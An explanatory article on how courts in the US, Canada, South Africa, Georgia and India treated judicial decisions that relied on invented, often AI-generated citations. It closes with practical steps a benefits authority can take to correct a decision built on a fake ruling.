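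In *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use*, Stieber (2026) quotes the appeal court's criticism that Wingate had treated this test as a formality. Wingate thought the plaintiffs had satisfied it by naming programmes and books they believed were at risk. He cited only two cases to conclude that the law violated free speech, and the appeal court found little more than a passing remark to support his view that the law was vague. The order would probably have failed on appeal even if its citations had been perfect.

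The false material mattered more in the decision to replace the judge. Legal 500's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) reproduces passages in which the appeal court noted that Judge Wingate had deleted the invented facts without explaining why the order should stand without them. The court inferred that he might have substantial difficulty setting aside views he had based on those facts. It added that a judge could be tempted, after such an embarrassment, to prove that his first conclusion was right. The court also relied on his mistakes of law, so AI was not the only ground for replacing him.

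It is unknown how much AI contributed to the legal mistakes. The opinion suggests, sarcastically, that Wingate's "AI agent" may have manipulated the law, but Wingate admitted only that a clerk had used AI to help draft the July order. Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the last paragraph, which contains the result, so only two of the three judges supported the opinion's harshest passages.

The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that AI had not told Wingate to grant the order (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*). That is probably true, but it does not answer an appeal judge's question about whether the court could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision (Brewer, 2026, *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*). The invented facts raise the same doubt, because a restraining order depends partly on evidence of harm,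 and the loss of programmes at three colleges would have been strong evidence. Wingate later explained that by "clerical" he had meant failures to confirm information, as opposed to errors in his core legal reasoning, but the unconfirmed information included facts that could have supported the order.

### When a false authority undoes a decision

Canada's Federal Court set a clearer rule in *Horvath v. Canada* on 3 November 2026. A Hungarian man had lived in Canada as a refugee since 2016. In 2024 a division of the Immigration and Refugee Board cancelled his status because a Hungarian court had convicted him of harassing his former partner. He said that he had not known about the case and that the police force he used to work for had invented the charges in retaliation.

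People who have committed a serious non-political crime before entering the country of refuge cannot be refugees, so the tribunal had to decide whether harassment was serious enough. It quoted the Federal Court as saying that Canadian courts had "consistently held" that it was, but no Federal Court decision contains the quotation.

Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reports that Judge Angus Grant sent the case back for a new decision after he found that the tribunal had relied on an invented quotation and made other errors. The quotation appeared to settle the pivotal question. Grant would have considered the error inconsequential if the tribunal had merely forgotten to give the reference for a real ruling, and he would not have been particularly concerned about an accurate paraphrase of established case law without a citation.

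Nobody has established that the tribunal used AI. The question did not come up in court, and the man's own lawyer doubts that it did, suggesting instead that the tribunal carelessly misread the case law it had received. The tribunal tells its members not to use AI when they decide cases or write decisions. Grant's reasoning does not depend on whether AI was used, because a ruling invented by a person supports a decision no better than one invented by AI.

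*Ghost authorities* (Hugo and Poshodi, 2026) describes *Molawa*, in which South Africa's Labour Court took the same approach. The chairperson of a disciplinary hearing had cited four cases, of which two did not exist and a third did not mean what he said it did. The employer argued that he must have had other cases in mind. The court refused to make readers guess which ones, and held that the source of the errors did not matter. If he had relied blindly on AI, the ruling could not stand. If the mistakes were his own, he had passed up a chance to explain them, which suggested that he had not thought independently about the law.

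Georgia's courts have had to deal with judges who signed orders drafted by one side's lawyer. In *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, three former employees alleged race discrimination, and their lawyer wrote the order that let the cases continue. Berman's (2026) *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* quotes the appeal court's ruling of June 2026, which found at least one hallucinated case, misquoted precedents and the wrong law on motions to dismiss. As in Mississippi, the order had serious faults apart from the fake case. The appeal court called the trial judge's failure to notice any of them "regrettable". CBS News' *Georgia appeals court warns against AI-generated fake legal citations* reports that the court reversed parts of the decision and sent the federal discrimination claims back for reconsideration under the correct legal standards.

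In the Supreme Court of Georgia's *Payne v. State* (2026), a prosecutor had used AI to draft an order that denied a convicted murderer a new trial. Nine of the order's citations referred to cases that did not exist or did not support the point. The Supreme Court vacated the order. *When False Law Became a Court Order* (Initial Report, 2026) adds that the trial judge had to issue a new order that neither party had prepared.

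A decision can also survive false citations. The Gauteng High Court's *FJL v TGO* (2026) concerned divorced South African parents who disagreed about their children's school. An acting (temporary) judge had ordered that the children stay at their private school while the father appealed. The two sides agreed on a list of 11 errors in the judge's citations. Some real cases had the wrong reference, some quotations came from other judgments, and *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, which the judge cited in five paragraphs, does not exist.

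All three appeal judges upheld the order. Two of them declined to discuss AI because they considered the order correct. They had looked at the evidence themselves and concluded that moving the children during the school year would harm them. The father's own lawyers accepted that the errors did not make the judgment void.

The courts' powers explain part of the difference from *Horvath*. The South African judges could decide for themselves whether the children should stay and give their own reasons, so they had less need to cancel an order because its reasons were bad. A Canadian court that reviews a tribunal usually sends a flawed decision back.

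Hugo and Poshodi report that India's Supreme Court has taken a stricter line, holding that a judgment must be set aside if it relies on nonexistent material. Under this rule, nobody has to guess how much a fake case influenced the judge, and judges have a strong reason to check the material they cite. But the rule can punish a party who did nothing wrong and deserved to win. In the South African case, it could have left two children's schooling uncertain even though the judgment's result was right.

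For a benefits office, a test like Grant's is more sensible, provided the authority must show why the decision stands without the false source. The table applies this test to the invented overpayment case.

| Error in the decision | Effect |
|---|---|
| The right rule, with the wrong regulation number | The decision stands, and the authority corrects the number |
| An invented ruling that only repeats what the regulations say | The decision stands if the authority explains that the regulations are enough |
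| An invented ruling that a posted letter always counts as read | An officer must decide again what the claimant could have known |
| An invented ruling that anyone with savings must repay | An officer must decide the waiver again, even if another refusal is likely |

The last two errors affect judgement and discretion, so nobody can be sure what the officer would have decided without them. A mistake about the time limit involves neither, so its effect is easier to assess.

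### Why the case counts are not error rates

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court cases that involve AI hallucinations. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 at the end of December, about a third as many. Matthew Lee, a barrister, keeps a similar list for the UK, which reached 100 entries on 28 October. Lee warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that the list includes suspected and disputed incidents, and that one judgment may account for several entries.

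Neither total is an error rate, because nobody knows how many documents people wrote with AI. If the number of AI-assisted filings quadrupled while the share with a fake citation halved, the number of cases would double even though the tools had become more reliable. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for fake citations, which raises the count without any change in the filings. Similarly, people without lawyers account for 64 percent of Lee's entries, but this does not show that they make more mistakes than lawyers do.

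The lists also miss many errors. Charlotin's database covers legal decisions about hallucinated content, not the larger number of fake citations in court filings, according to his description reproduced in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*. Most of the cases concern what parties submitted, so they are a poor guide to how often judges and officials make such errors. A benefit decision that nobody challenges in a tribunal will never appear in either list, even if it cites false rulings.

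### Correcting the decision

Suppose the officer in the overpayment case demands the money in June 2026, relying on the invented ruling that a posted letter always counts as read. In September a colleague looks for the ruling and finds that it does not exist.

#### Tell the people affected

The authority should stop any deductions and write to the claimant at once, before it knows whether the result will change. In Mississippi the state's lawyers spotted the errors within two days, but a claimant may have no lawyer to do that. The letter can be short:

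> Our decision of 10 June relied on a court ruling that does not exist. We have stopped taking money from your payments, and a different officer will make a new decision on your case. You can send us anything you would like them to consider. You do not need to appeal to get this new decision.

The authority should also explain what happens to any appeal deadline. Berman points to a US case in which a litigant forfeited the argument that the court had relied on fictional cases. An authority that made the mistake should not use a claimant's delay against them.

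#### Keep the original

Wingate removed his first order from public view because he feared that people, including those without lawyers, might cite it. He noted that the docket recorded the replacement and that the clerk's office would keep a copy. A clear "withdrawn" label would have addressed his reasonable concern. The state argued that newspapers had already quoted the false passages, and that removing the original made the resulting confusion hard to clear up. According to PJ Media, the appeals court thanked the state for supplying a copy.

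The new decision also needs its own date and a note of what changed. Wingate's replacement bore the first order's filing date, and Grassley (2025) complained that it was not labeled "corrected" at the top and did not mention the earlier version. Wingate answered that no policy required such a label, but an authority can easily adopt such a policy.

#### Decide again

A different officer should decide the case again from the evidence and the official text of the law, without the old draft, because editing that draft would probably preserve much of its reasoning. Georgia's requirement of an order that neither party had prepared serves a similar purpose. Changing the officer takes time, so an office could do it only in cases that involve disputed facts or discretion, or in which the first officer has defended the mistake. The first officer can correct an error such as a wrong regulation number.

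The new decision may reach the same result if real law and evidence support it. If the mistake favoured the claimant, the authority must first check whether the law allows it to reopen the case.

#### Search for similar cases

If the authority has kept the tool's logs, it can search them for the name of the invented ruling. This will miss cases in which the tool cited a different invented ruling for the same false rule, so the authority should also list every decision made since it began using the tool that depended on whether a claimant had read a letter. If there are 400 and each takes 12 minutes to review, the work will take 80 hours. The authority should start with claimants who are already repaying.

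False text can spread in other ways. The *Cousins* citation reached the injunction because Wingate adopted an earlier order without checking it again. In a benefits office, the invented ruling could end up in a letter template, in staff guidance or in the store that the tool searches. The tool could then retrieve it with a source that appears genuine. Wingate's letter does not mention any search of the clerk's other drafts.

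#### Assign responsibility

One named person should manage the correction until every affected claimant has an answer. Finding out who was at fault is a separate job, and the first suspect may be innocent. The South African acting judge's decision attributed some of the false references to a junior barrister, but lawyers for both sides confirmed that she had not supplied them. Office records similarly showed that the paralegal in *Ayinde* was not to blame.

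Lawyers have faced more direct consequences than judges. Georgia's Supreme Court suspended the prosecutor in *Payne* from practising before it for six months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026), while the trial judge had to write a new order. Grassley noted that a lawyer in another case assigned to Wingate had to explain false citations under oath, weeks after Wingate declined to explain his own.

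The South African case involved an acting judge, and acting judges fall outside the usual system of judicial discipline, as Nzimande explains in *Judges under AI scrutiny*. Judge Ingrid Opperman, the third member of the appeal court, therefore referred the matter to the body that regulates lawyers. She thought AI was the most plausible explanation for *Lubbe* but made no finding, because the acting judge had not had a chance to respond.

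Wingate took unspecified action over his clerk's conduct but accepted that checking the cases in his opinions was his own job. Similarly, in the overpayment case, the officer who signed is responsible for relying on a ruling they had not opened. Whoever runs the tool is responsible if it keeps producing fake rulings after the first report. If a manager allowed four minutes for a 12-minute check, the manager shares responsibility.
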